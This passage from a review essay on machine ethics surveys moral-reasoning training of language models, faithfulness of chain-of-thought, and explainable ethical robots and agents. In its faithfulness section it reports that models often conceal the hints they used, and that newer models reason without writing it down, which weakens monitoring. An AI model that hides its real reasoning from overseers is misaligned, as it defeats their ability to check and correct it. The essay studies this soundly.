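Results from the companies are mixed too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes one model trained on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well and the text explains why, and another trained on scenarios in which AIs behave badly. The models differed on questions close to the scenarios, but training in reasoning reduced the difference, and they did not differ consistently on more realistic tasks. This result is compatible with that of Kutasov and colleagues, because they combined their documents with other training, while OpenAI gave its models no safety training afterwards.

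*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvement extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. Training can therefore carry over to new situations without documents about principles.

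Anthropic has become more cautious since *Teaching Claude Why*. In December 2026, seven months after the results on the dilemmas, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The three dilemmas also cannot show how a newer model will behave in the far more varied situations of actual use.

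### Carrying a moral framework over to new cases

A different approach is to train a model to follow one moral theory and see whether it applies the theory to unfamiliar cases. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) used 680 two-option dilemmas on which people tend to disagree. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, choosing an option each time. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be fit to fight again. The model chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian and to spare him in the other two roles.

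An and Du then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. A response earned 3 points for choosing the option that fitted the theory, lost 1 point for choosing the other option and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word typical of the theory, up to 2 points. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point, even with the full score for vocabulary, while a right choice earned at least 3.

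The researchers tested the models on 50 other dilemmas. They first calculated s(f), the share of choices that matched theory f, and then converted the three shares into scores that add up to 1:

score(f) = exp(s(f)/τ) / Σ exp(s(g)/τ)

where the sum runs over all three theories g, and the constant τ controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
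|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as a utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as a deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

These figures may make the models' behaviour look more dramatic than it was. If τ is 0.1 and a model's choices match utilitarianism in 80% of cases and each of the other theories in 40%, its utilitarian score would be about 0.96. A score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. An and Du also report each model's best score during training, measured on the test dilemmas themselves. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then fell.

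Training on virtue ethics, the theory that Akrout and Steinbauer prefer, produced no improvement. An and Du suggest this is because the model already leaned towards that theory.

The two successful models applied what they had learned to new dilemmas, though these came from the same collection as the training dilemmas. It is less clear that training on reasons helped, because An and Du did not train a comparison model on choices alone. Their reward also counted words without checking the argument, so a response could have earned the full bonus by mentioning the right concepts even if its reasoning did not lead to its choice.

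### Justifications that do not match choices

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of mismatch in 13 language models. They gave the models six dilemmas, including Heinz and the drug, and collected more than 600 responses. Other language models then sorted the justifications into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest two stages are about punishment and self-interest, the middle two about social expectations and rules, and the highest two about abstract principles such as human rights.

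Of the models' justifications, 86% were at Stages 5 and 6, which appeal to abstract principles, compared with about 20% among people, who mostly reason at Stage 4. Even the smallest model usually gave justifications of this kind, and asking the models to reason step by step made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers because people who rate responses during training tend to reward such language.

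For most models, however, reasons and choices broadly agreed. The association between the two was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only some models regularly gave a Stage 5 or 6 justification for a choice that the researchers considered typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gap was widest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest in large models trained specifically to reason.

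Even this finding depends on whether a choice can be assigned a stage apart from the reason for it. A person who decides that Heinz should obey the law may simply be following rules, or may believe that a just society depends on them. A choice that looks like Stage 4 may therefore have a Stage 5 justification.

Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges are another weakness, because they are language models with similar training and may favour the same phrases. The study also covers only what models wrote about hypothetical cases. The dispatcher that endorsed its charter but chose the cheapest crew is a clearer example of decisions contradicting stated principles, because the researchers could calculate which crew the charter required.

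### Whether written reasoning is faithful

A model's stated reasons can also match its choice without having produced it. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only 1% to 20% of cases. In 2026, Young measured faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% in 12 models with public weights, and found that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

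The same summary reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. If the score ignores the reasoning, training does nothing to keep the reasoning connected to the answer. The summary also describes a version of the erasure test in which researchers corrupted individual steps of a chain of thought. Steps affected the answer up to a point 70% to 85% of the way through, and later steps had no effect, so it can be that only part of the written reasoning contributes to the answer.

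*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different test. One model explains a decision, and other models try to predict what it will do in related cases, with and without the explanation. If they get 30 of 100 predictions wrong without it and 20 wrong with it, the explanation has removed a third of the errors. Explanations reduced errors for every model tested, by 11.0% to 36.5%. This is valuable to users who want to know what a system will do next. But even the best explanations left about two thirds of the errors, and an explanation can help people predict behaviour without describing its cause.

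These percentages measure different things, so they do not combine into one estimate of how faithful language models are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model may give a different answer and explanation each time it receives the same question, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision being explained.

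Developers have not settled on a standard test for faithfulness. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not systematically include results in its safety reports.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can reach a decision without writing anything down depends less on the reasons it gives. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's activations directly to catch misconduct its text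 doesn't reveal.

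## An eldercare robot that can justify its choices

People can check a machine's reasons more easily if it chooses its actions using a principle they can read. The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, and Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute designed an eldercare robot that works this way. Their 2018 paper, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describes a simulated version and a physical one.

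The robot has six possible actions. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has not moved for a while, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or seek tasks.

### Scoring the actions

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, base the method on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, which are binding unless another duty overrides them. They prefer this approach to theories with a single absolute duty, such as utilitarianism, because they think all such theories have exceptions. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) builds a similar medication robot on virtue ethics instead.

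The eldercare robot has seven duties: to honour commitments, stay ready for work, minimise harm, do good, avoid neglecting the patient, respect the patient's autonomy and prevent long periods of immobility. Its sensors and stored instructions give it ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree turns these perceptions into a score for each action on each duty. A score of 2 means the action strongly satisfies the duty, and −2 means it strongly violates the duty. The program learned the tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist.

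*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives these scores for a situation where a reminder appears to be due. The table omits three duties on which every action scores 0.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
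| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Charging is the robot's best action for staying ready, reminding is best for keeping commitments, and seeking tasks is best for doing good. The robot needs a principle to decide which of these goals matters most.

### Learning a principle from cases

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program that learns such principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Each case compares two actions. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one and looks for a rule of this form:

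action 1 is preferable to action 2 if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₁₂ and …) or (Δd₁ ≥ v₂₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂₂ and …) or …

Here Δd₁ is the difference between the two actions on duty 1, and each v is a minimum that the program learns. Each bracket is a clause, and satisfying one clause is enough.

*Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* (Anderson and Anderson) gives a simple case with two duties, minimising harm and respecting autonomy. A patient refuses medicine, and the robot must decide whether to notify an overseer. On these two duties, notifying scores (1, −1) and not notifying scores (−1, 1). The ethicists judge that preventing harm matters more here, so notifying is preferred and the difference is (1, −1) − (−1, 1) = (2, −2). GenEth must accept this difference and reject its reverse, (−2, 2).

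It starts with every minimum as low as possible, so the rule accepts everything, then raises the minimums until the rule rejects the reversed case. For this case alone, "harm ≥ −1" is enough.

Now add an invented case in which skipping the medicine does no harm, and the ethicists want the robot to respect the refusal. Not notifying scores (0, 1) and notifying scores (0, −1). GenEth must accept (0, 2) and reject (0, −2), but the existing rule accepts both. No single clause can accept both correct differences and reject both reversed ones, so GenEth adds another:

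harm ≥ 1, or (harm ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1)

The robot should therefore notify the overseer if doing so prevents harm, and otherwise respect the refusal. Anderson and Anderson report a principle for medication reminders that has the same two clauses, but it adds a condition about benefit to one of them and includes a third clause for actions with a much greater benefit.

Ethicists sometimes give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. GenEth treats this as a contradiction, and they must then name a feature that differs between the cases or score an existing feature more finely. This process can add duties to the list.

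The method needs few cases. GenEth derived a five-clause principle for driver assistance from six cases. MedEthEx, an earlier program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, needed four training cases to produce a principle that gave an answer for all 18 combinations of three duties, though those answers could still be wrong.

### Reminding or charging

Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, print the ten clauses of the robot's principle. To compare reminding with charging, subtract the scores in the table above. Reminding is 2 points better on commitments and 2 points worse on readiness, and the actions are equal on everything else. Only one clause accepts this difference:

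commitments ≥ 1, readiness ≥ −3, harm ≥ 0, good ≥ −2, immobility ≥ 0

Keeping a commitment can thus justify a loss of up to 3 points of readiness if the action is no worse on harm or immobility and at most 2 points worse on doing good. Charging cannot be preferable to reminding, because it is 2 points worse on commitments and no clause allows a loss of more than 1 point there. Reminding is therefore preferable to charging. It is also preferable to the other four actions under the same clause, so the robot reminds the patient, as in the example by Anderson and colleagues.

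The scores change with the situation. Anderson and Anderson imagine a resident who is busy talking and asks the robot to come back later. The robot agrees because the resident's autonomy outweighs a small benefit. When the resident ignores a second reminder and a doctor has said that missing this dose will soon cause a lot of pain, the robot fetches a nurse.

### How ethicists checked the principles

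Anderson and Anderson tested four principles learned with GenEth in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driver assistance. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the principles. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the principle.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%). About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, where the principles reproduce the verdicts used to derive them. Those questions show whether other ethicists share the verdicts, and only the remaining 40% test whether a principle gives the right verdict in new cases.

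The test covered four narrower principles, not the ten clauses that rank the robot's six actions, and it compared verdicts rather than explanations. The robot versions show that a machine can run on such a principle but can't establish whether its choices are right.

### Turning the choice into arguments

According to Liao and colleagues, the existing robot "cannot provide explanations" because much of the knowledge behind its choices is implicit. They make this knowledge explicit with an argumentation framework, a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others. In their version, each argument rests on assumptions, and one argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's assumptions.

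A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another. The set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. One cautious way to find such a set is to accept every argument that has no attackers, reject every argument they attack, and repeat with the remaining arguments. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension.

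For the choice between reminding and charging, each action that satisfies at least one duty gets an argument that assumes its consequences are acceptable. Warning, notifying and engaging satisfy none, so the framework leaves them out. Further arguments come from the principle:

| Argument | Content | Attacked by |
|---|---|---|
| A | Remind the patient | – |
| B | Charge the battery | D, F |
| C | Seek tasks | E |
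| D | Charging is unacceptable, because reminding ranks above it | – |
| E | Seeking tasks is unacceptable, because reminding ranks above it | – |
| F | Charging is unacceptable, because seeking tasks ranks above it | E |

Nothing attacks A, D or E, so the framework accepts them. E defeats the argument for seeking tasks. It also defeats F, an argument against charging that assumes seeking tasks is acceptable. Even without F, D still defeats the argument for charging, so reminding is the only action left.

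A program could turn D into a sentence: "I reminded the patient instead of charging because this kept a commitment, did no extra harm and did not reduce my readiness too much." Liao and colleagues think people may find such arguments easier to follow than a trace of logical deductions, but they did not test this with users.

They also propose using arguments to check the robot's perceptions, which the existing robot accepts as facts. Suppose the sensors indicate that the battery is both low and fully charged. A full charge is a reason to reject the low reading only if the battery is working normally. If another reading shows that the battery is abnormal, the robot discards that reason and concludes that the battery is low. This helps when readings conflict, but if the robot fails to hear a patient refuse medicine, there may be no conflicting reading to expose the mistake.

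### Whether the arguments are the robot's real grounds

The robot chooses by sorting its actions with the principle, not by comparing arguments, and the framework reconstructs the result. This reconstruction uses the same scores and clauses as the robot, so it is much closer to the decision than one that uses unrelated background knowledge. Liao and colleagues also offer a proof that the actions the framework justifies are the ones the robot could choose.

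The explanation can still misstate what the choice depended on. In the main example, the patient has refused medicine and the robot issues a warning. The published explanation cites one clause that ranks warning above charging, but another of the ten clauses ranks them the same way, so warning would still rank above charging if a developer deleted the cited clause. A complete explanation would include both clauses.

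The framework and the robot can also disagree. In the following invented example, three actions score 1 on autonomy and differ only on readiness and good:

| Action | Readiness | Good |
|---|---|---|
| X | −2 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | −1 |

Under one of the robot's clauses, an action ranks above another if it does at least 1 point more good and loses no more than 3 points of readiness. This puts X above Y and Y above Z. Under another clause, an action ranks higher if it gains at least 3 points of readiness and loses no more than 2 points of good, which puts Z above X. No clause supports any of the opposite rankings, so the ranking of the three actions is circular.

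A sorting program would still put one of them first, and which one could depend on the order of comparison. The framework would accept none of the three, since each has an attacker that it can defeat only by relying on another rejected argument. The proof by Liao and colleagues assumes that the action at the top of the list ranks at least as high as every other, and no action in a circle does. This matters in practice only if the robot's decision tree can produce such scores, but a developer could check for circles before anyone uses the robot.

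Even a perfect match would explain only how the scores led to the choice. If a patient's daughter asks why charging counts as a violation of the duty to do good, the answer lies in the examples the decision tree learned from. She might also ask why a commitment outweighs readiness. Anderson and Anderson suggest answering such questions by tracing a clause back to the cases behind it, so that the robot could cite a similar case on which ethicists agreed. GenEth records these links, but Liao and colleagues leave it to future work to add them to the arguments.

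### Letting the arguments make the decision

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, derive the decision from the arguments. The same arguments would then explain the decision, so the system would not need to reconstruct an explanation afterwards.

The example is a hospital robot that serves three patients. When a patient calls, the robot can answer or charge its battery. Patients cannot state a priority, because they might exaggerate it, so the robot does not know whether the patient needs a glass of water or resuscitation. It knows only how likely each task is.

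A robot that only maximised expected utility might leave a dying patient to save power for several likely emergencies later. Baum and colleagues argue that people would not trust such a robot, even if they accepted the calculation. They therefore add moral principles, such as a duty to answer urgent requests.

The robot builds its argument graph in three steps. It first considers every possible case and finds which options each applicable principle permits. It then adds up the support for each option:

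force(option) = Σ P(case) × relevance(principle)

where the sum runs over the combinations of case and principle that permit the option. Finally, it adds the option's expected utility and chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90% chance that the patient wants water. The battery is too low for the robot to fetch water and return to the charger, so one principle tells it to charge if the request is minor. The other numbers in this example are also invented:

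| | Answer | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Moral force | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| Expected utility | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 9.5 |

The robot answers the call, and the stored graph shows that the reason was a small chance of an emergency. This is the real reason for the decision, because changing that chance can change the action. If it were 2%, the totals would be 4 for answering and 9.9 for charging, and the robot would leave to charge. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue. They suggest stricter rules for dangerous uses such as weapons.

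An explanation drawn from the graph could still mislead if it left out the expected utility. With a 10% chance of an emergency and a utility of 8 for charging, the totals would be 12 for answering and 12.5 for charging. The robot would go to charge although the moral reasons favoured answering, and an explanation that mentioned only the principle about minor requests would not show this. Baum and colleagues do not say how to extract a useful explanation from the graph. They also note that if a learned black box made the decision, a graph built afterwards might be only a rationalisation. The 2017 design by Doran and colleagues has the same problem.

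### Principles fixed in advance

Akrout and Steinbauer complain that robots of this kind need every principle fixed in advance. This is true of the proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which people have to choose the principles and their relevance, but less true of the eldercare robot. A program called GenEth induced the robot's ten clauses from cases, so its designers did not write them, and the clauses can rank pairs of actions that no ethicist has considered. If a new case exposes a mistake, the ethicists can add it and let GenEth revise the principle.

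However, people fixed much of the system in advance, including the six actions, the ten perceptions and the examples behind the scores. None of the perceptions detects a patient choking on the medicine, so even a perfect principle would not help in that case. The robot also cannot revise its principle while it works. Akrout and Steinbauer's own agent has a similar limit, because its engine can deduce only what its knowledge base supports.

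Anderson and Anderson defend a narrow scope, arguing that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. But it may be hard to separate disputed decisions from the rest. The most disputed part of their test concerned whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind, and a robot that brings medicine will face a milder version of that choice whenever a patient refuses it.

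## Agents that decide by weighing moral reasons

Unlike the eldercare robot, agents designed by a group at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence can revise their moral rules while they work, because they learn them from an adviser's corrections. Each correction states what the agent should have done and why, much like a parent's "don't do that because you may hurt someone". The agents reason with these corrections using a theory by the philosopher John Horty.

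### Reasons as default rules

Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, treats a reason as the premise of a default rule. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give an example. You have arranged to meet Emma for lunch, but on the way you find your friend Max drowning in a canal. A reason theory for this case has three parts:

- **Background facts:** you promised to meet Emma, Max is drowning, and you can't both meet Emma and rescue Max.
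- **Defaults:** if you promised to meet Emma, meet her; if Max is drowning, rescue him.
- **A priority order:** the rescue default outranks the lunch default.

The default rules in the driving program AUTO-DISCERN have to state their exceptions, but the lunch default doesn't mention drowning because the priority order settles the conflict.

Horty's logic looks for a set of defaults that a person could consistently act on. It calls any set of defaults a scenario. A default is binding in a scenario if it meets three conditions:

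1. Its premise follows from the background facts and the scenario's conclusions.
2. Its conclusion does not contradict those facts and conclusions.
3. No higher-ranking default whose premise holds has a conclusion that rules it out.

A scenario is proper if it contains all the binding defaults and no others. The example has four scenarios:

| Defaults in the scenario | Defaults that are binding in it | Proper? |
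|---|---|---|
| None | Rescue | No |
| Lunch | None | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Lunch and rescue | None | No |

In the scenario with only the lunch default, for example, the rescue default contradicts the plan to have lunch, and the higher-ranking rescue default overrides the lunch default. Neither default is binding, so the scenario is not proper. The only proper scenario is the one in which the agent rescues Max. The promise is still a reason, and it would determine the decision if Max were safe.

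### When neither reason outranks the other

The order does not have to rank every pair of defaults. Nair and Horty imagine that you have accidentally promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins, and the promises are equally strong. They also cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, two duties that seem impossible to compare.

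The twins example has two proper scenarios, one for each dinner. In a review of Horty's book, which has the same title as the article, Thomason (2012) describes two ways to derive obligations from these scenarios. One accepts whatever at least one proper scenario supports, so you ought to dine with each twin, although you can't do both. The other accepts only what every proper scenario supports, so you ought to dine with one twin or the other. This avoids conflicting obligations but does not tell you which dinner to attend.

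Ranking reasons also differs slightly from weighing them. In another example from Nair and Horty, a man would rather skip an inconvenient wedding. The chance to see one of his aunts there would not change his mind, but the chance to see both would. If the inconvenience outranks the reason to see each aunt, a priority order can't explain why he should go. Someone has to add another default for seeing both aunts and rank it above the inconvenience. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how that rank would follow from the ranks of the separate reasons. The hospital robot that adds up numerical support for each option does not have this problem.

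Thomason also points out the difficulty of explaining how anyone learns defaults in the first place. A bird that doesn't fly may be an exception to the rule that birds fly or evidence against it, and he doubts that anyone has a good theory of how to tell. The agent itself doesn't need such a theory if an adviser supplies both the default and its rank.

### A delivery agent that accepts corrections

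In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) set out a formal design for an agent that decides by weighing moral reasons. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) developed the design further and built a working version. The agent uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its task is to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People walk around nearby and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can knock them off the bridge by moving into them.

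A separate reasoning unit infers the agent's moral obligations. It has no defaults at the start. At each step it does the following:

1. It receives the morally relevant facts, such as "there is a person on the bridge" or "there is a person in the water".
2. It checks whether any single action would satisfy all the obligations that its defaults derive from these facts. If not, it adds the conflict to the background facts.
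3. It finds the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random so that the agent does not stand still.
4. If the chosen scenario contains a task, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that task takes control. If it contains only prohibitions, the agent continues its delivery, but a filter blocks the actions that would violate them.

The adviser, whom Dargasz calls a "moral judge", steps in when the agent violates an obligation. Suppose the agent waits for someone to cross the bridge while another person is drowning. The adviser replies that the agent should have rescued the person because they were in the water. The unit adds this default if it is missing, then ranks it above every default in the scenario it had chosen, so rescuing now outranks not pushing.

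Baum, Dargasz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of justification. An action is internally justified if the reasons the agent has support it, and externally justified if the reasons that really apply support it. The reasoning unit is designed to ensure internal justification. Whether the action is also externally justified depends on what the adviser has taught.

### Results on the bridge

Dargasz tested the agent in a simulated 7-by-7 grid. One person crossed the bridge, and another walked along the far shore to a spot where they fell in. The simulation supplied the morally relevant facts, and the adviser was a program with fixed rules, so the test did not cover perception or human advice. Over 100 rounds of feedback, the agent learned both defaults and their ranking.

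For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on rewards alone, using a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that makes the moral rewards large enough to take precedence over the delivery. The table covers 1,000 test rounds for each agent.

| | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rounds with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
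| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its obligations in 44 rounds and pushed someone 44 times, so it evidently did what the adviser had taught it. The reward-trained agent never pushed anyone because it had learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the water in time. It had also learned where the other person would fall in and went there to wait.

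Dargasz argues that the reward-trained agent had adapted to the quirks of one simulation, and that a real robot could not count on knowing how long someone will stay afloat. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but the 44 pushes still show a weakness in the reason-based agent. It treats an action as part of a rescue only if the rescue network selects that action, so waiting for a moment counts as a failure to rescue even when there is time to wait. If the agent explained that it could not meet both obligations, the explanation would be true only under this narrow definition of a rescue.

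In a second test, Dargasz made the outcomes depend on chance. Each round began with the agent facing a person on the bridge while someone else was in the water. If the agent moved into the person on the bridge, it had a 50% chance of pushing them in.

| Chance of drowning at each step | People pushed in 1,000 rounds | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| about 11% | 458 | 719 |
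| 30% | 450 | 413 |

By a rough calculation, waiting one more step when the chance of drowning was 10% would have lost about 76 of the 761 rescues. It would also have prevented the 456 pushes if the bridge had cleared in that time. At 30%, waiting would have lost about 124 rescues. Someone who knew these odds might reasonably wait, especially at 10%, but the agent never does, because its ranking does not account for probabilities.

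Dargasz sees some advantage in this. An agent trained on rewards might suddenly change its behaviour when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, though the difference hardly matters morally. But she accepts that an agent should be able to consider likely consequences. Her agent ranks its reasons in a fixed order. Horty's theory could make the ranking more flexible, because it allows defaults about which other defaults take priority. For example, one default could rank not pushing above rescuing if the bridge is about to clear.

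### The right duty and the wrong action

After the place where people fall into the water changed, the reason-based agent still inferred that it had to rescue them, but its rescue network led it to the old spot. It made 99 rescues, although someone was in the water in 396 rounds. The reward-trained agent did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 such rounds. Dargasz could fix the reason-based agent by retraining only the rescue network, whereas the reward-trained agent needed new rewards and complete retraining.

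Another pair of layouts had two bridges, with a person standing permanently on one of them. When Dargasz moved this person to the other bridge, the agent pushed people off 438 times in 1,000 rounds. The agent still had the duty not to push, but the network that predicts which actions risk a push had never been trained with a person in that position, so the filter let the action through. A record of the agent's reasoning could have listed this duty even as the agent pushed someone. Retraining this network stopped the pushes, but the agent then completed only 586 deliveries because it kept trying to use the blocked bridge. Dargasz had to retrain the delivery network as well.

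The agent and its adviser also used different definitions of the duties. The adviser's program counted any step onto an occupied bridge as a violation, while the agent had learned only to avoid knocking people off. The adviser therefore kept issuing corrections, which the agent ignored because it had already inferred the duty they named. This kind of correction can supply a missing reason but can't change which actions the agent counts as satisfying that reason.

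### Correcting a therapy assistant

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents of almost any design, including language models. In GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment), a moral module infers which kinds of action are permissible, and the original agent chooses among them. Another module enforces the result.

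Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant, which they do not offer as an endorsement of AI therapy. It begins with two defaults:

- **Privacy:** if X is private data, protect X.
- **Wishes:** if the patient expresses the wish X, follow X.

The wishes default outranks the privacy default. Because X is a variable, each default applies to any data or wish that the module recognises.

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The module classifies the patient's location as private data and infers only an obligation to protect it. The assistant can't send effective help without revealing the location, so it does nothing.

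The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module has no such rule, so it adds a third default:

- **Harm:** if the harm X is foreseeable, report X.

It ranks the new default above the privacy default, the only one that applied in this case. If the patient sent the same message again, the module would now require a report. It can pass on the facts, defaults and inferences it used as a justification, which in this case would amount to the following:

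```
Report the risk of self-harm                        (harm default)
├─ The patient intends to hurt themselves           (recognised fact)
└─ The duty to protect the location gives way
   ├─ An effective report would reveal the location (conflict)
   └─ The harm default outranks the privacy default (learned from the adviser)
```

A patient or clinic that disagrees can see which ranking to challenge. The justification is also faithful to the moral inference, since the module used these steps to reach the obligation.

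### A conflict that the module leaves open

Jahn and colleagues then have the patient add "please do not intervene in my plan". All three defaults now apply. The harm default still outranks the privacy default, but no correction has ranked it against the wishes default. The module therefore permits the assistant to either report the risk or follow the patient's wish.

The original agent chooses between the two permissible options, perhaps by estimating how likely the patient is to carry out the plan or considering which option better serves the therapy. In the example, it decides to report the risk. The module can explain why both options were permissible, but not why the agent chose to report. If the agent is a language model, it decides the most difficult moral question in the example even though its reasoning is the hardest part of the system to inspect.

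The gap may also persist. An adviser who approves of the report makes no correction, so the module learns no ranking, and the assistant might follow the patient's wish next time. The order of the cases also affects what the module learns. If the message with the wish had come first, the assistant would have acted on both the privacy and wishes defaults, and the same correction would have ranked the harm default above both.

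Another problem is that the published list of what the module permits omits the duty to protect the patient's privacy, even though an assistant that follows the wish not to intervene and reports nothing has no reason to reveal the patient's location. The duty is missing because, under Horty's definition, a higher-ranking default can defeat another even in a scenario that does not act on the higher-ranking one. Read literally, the rules would let the assistant follow the wish and still tell an advertiser where the patient is.

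### Recognising facts and actions

The moral inference depends on another component to recognise the relevant facts. The patient in the example states the danger outright, but another patient might write only that they will not need next week's appointment. If a learned detector misses that hint, the harm default does not apply, and the omission will not appear in the justification, as with AUTO-DISCERN and the missed cyclist.

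The system must also judge whether an action belongs to a permitted kind. Jahn and colleagues suggest that a phone call might not count as reporting a risk if the number is not an emergency number. It is less clear whether a call to the patient's sister should count, or a message that names the park but not the patient. They want to define kinds of action in a formal logic but leave the details to future work. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues had also assumed that the agent already knew which actions fulfil each duty. The 438 pushes show what can happen when a network has to learn this and gets it wrong.

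### Relying on the adviser

The agent adds mistaken corrections to its theory as readily as sound ones. If an adviser taught the therapy assistant that a patient's wish always outranks a risk of harm, the assistant would not intervene with suicidal patients who wished to be left alone, and it would give a logically valid justification. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the theory depends on the quality of the feedback. They suggest that the adviser could be a user, an expert committee or a set of principles that emerged from public debate.

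Dargasz is wary of relying on public opinion because popular approval does not make a reason good. She proposes involving ethicists and starting the agent with some reasons that many ethical theories support. Neither step would remove disagreement. Anderson and Anderson avoid it by leaving out decisions on which ethicists differ, but an adviser who corrects an agent while it is operating has to respond to whatever cases come up.

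Disagreement between advisers could even disable the reasoning unit. Suppose one adviser ranks rescuing above not pushing, and another later ranks not pushing above rescuing. Dargasz's published procedure adds rankings but never removes them, so each default would outrank the other. Whenever they conflicted, each would defeat the other, and the only proper scenario would be the empty one. The agent would infer no obligation to either person and continue with its delivery. Repeating either correction would not help, because the procedure ranks a default only above those in the chosen scenario, which would now be empty. A developer could prevent this by having the program check for circular rankings and refer them to the advisers to resolve.

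### Evidence for the full system

Jahn and colleagues report no evaluation of GRACE as a whole. They cite two proof-of-concept programs that Dargasz released in January 2026, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but these citations are to software, not papers with results. The bridge tests evaluated an earlier version of the approach, with two moral duties and an adviser that never revised its judgments.

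The group is developing a full implementation and plans to measure how much the moral guidance slows the agent down or impairs its main task. It also plans to test how reliably the agent meets its obligations in new situations, and whether the system can learn from real human overseers. People may name the right action and the right reason less consistently than a program does, especially in difficult cases such as that of the patient who asks the assistant not to intervene.

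## Do these systems decide and explain as people do?

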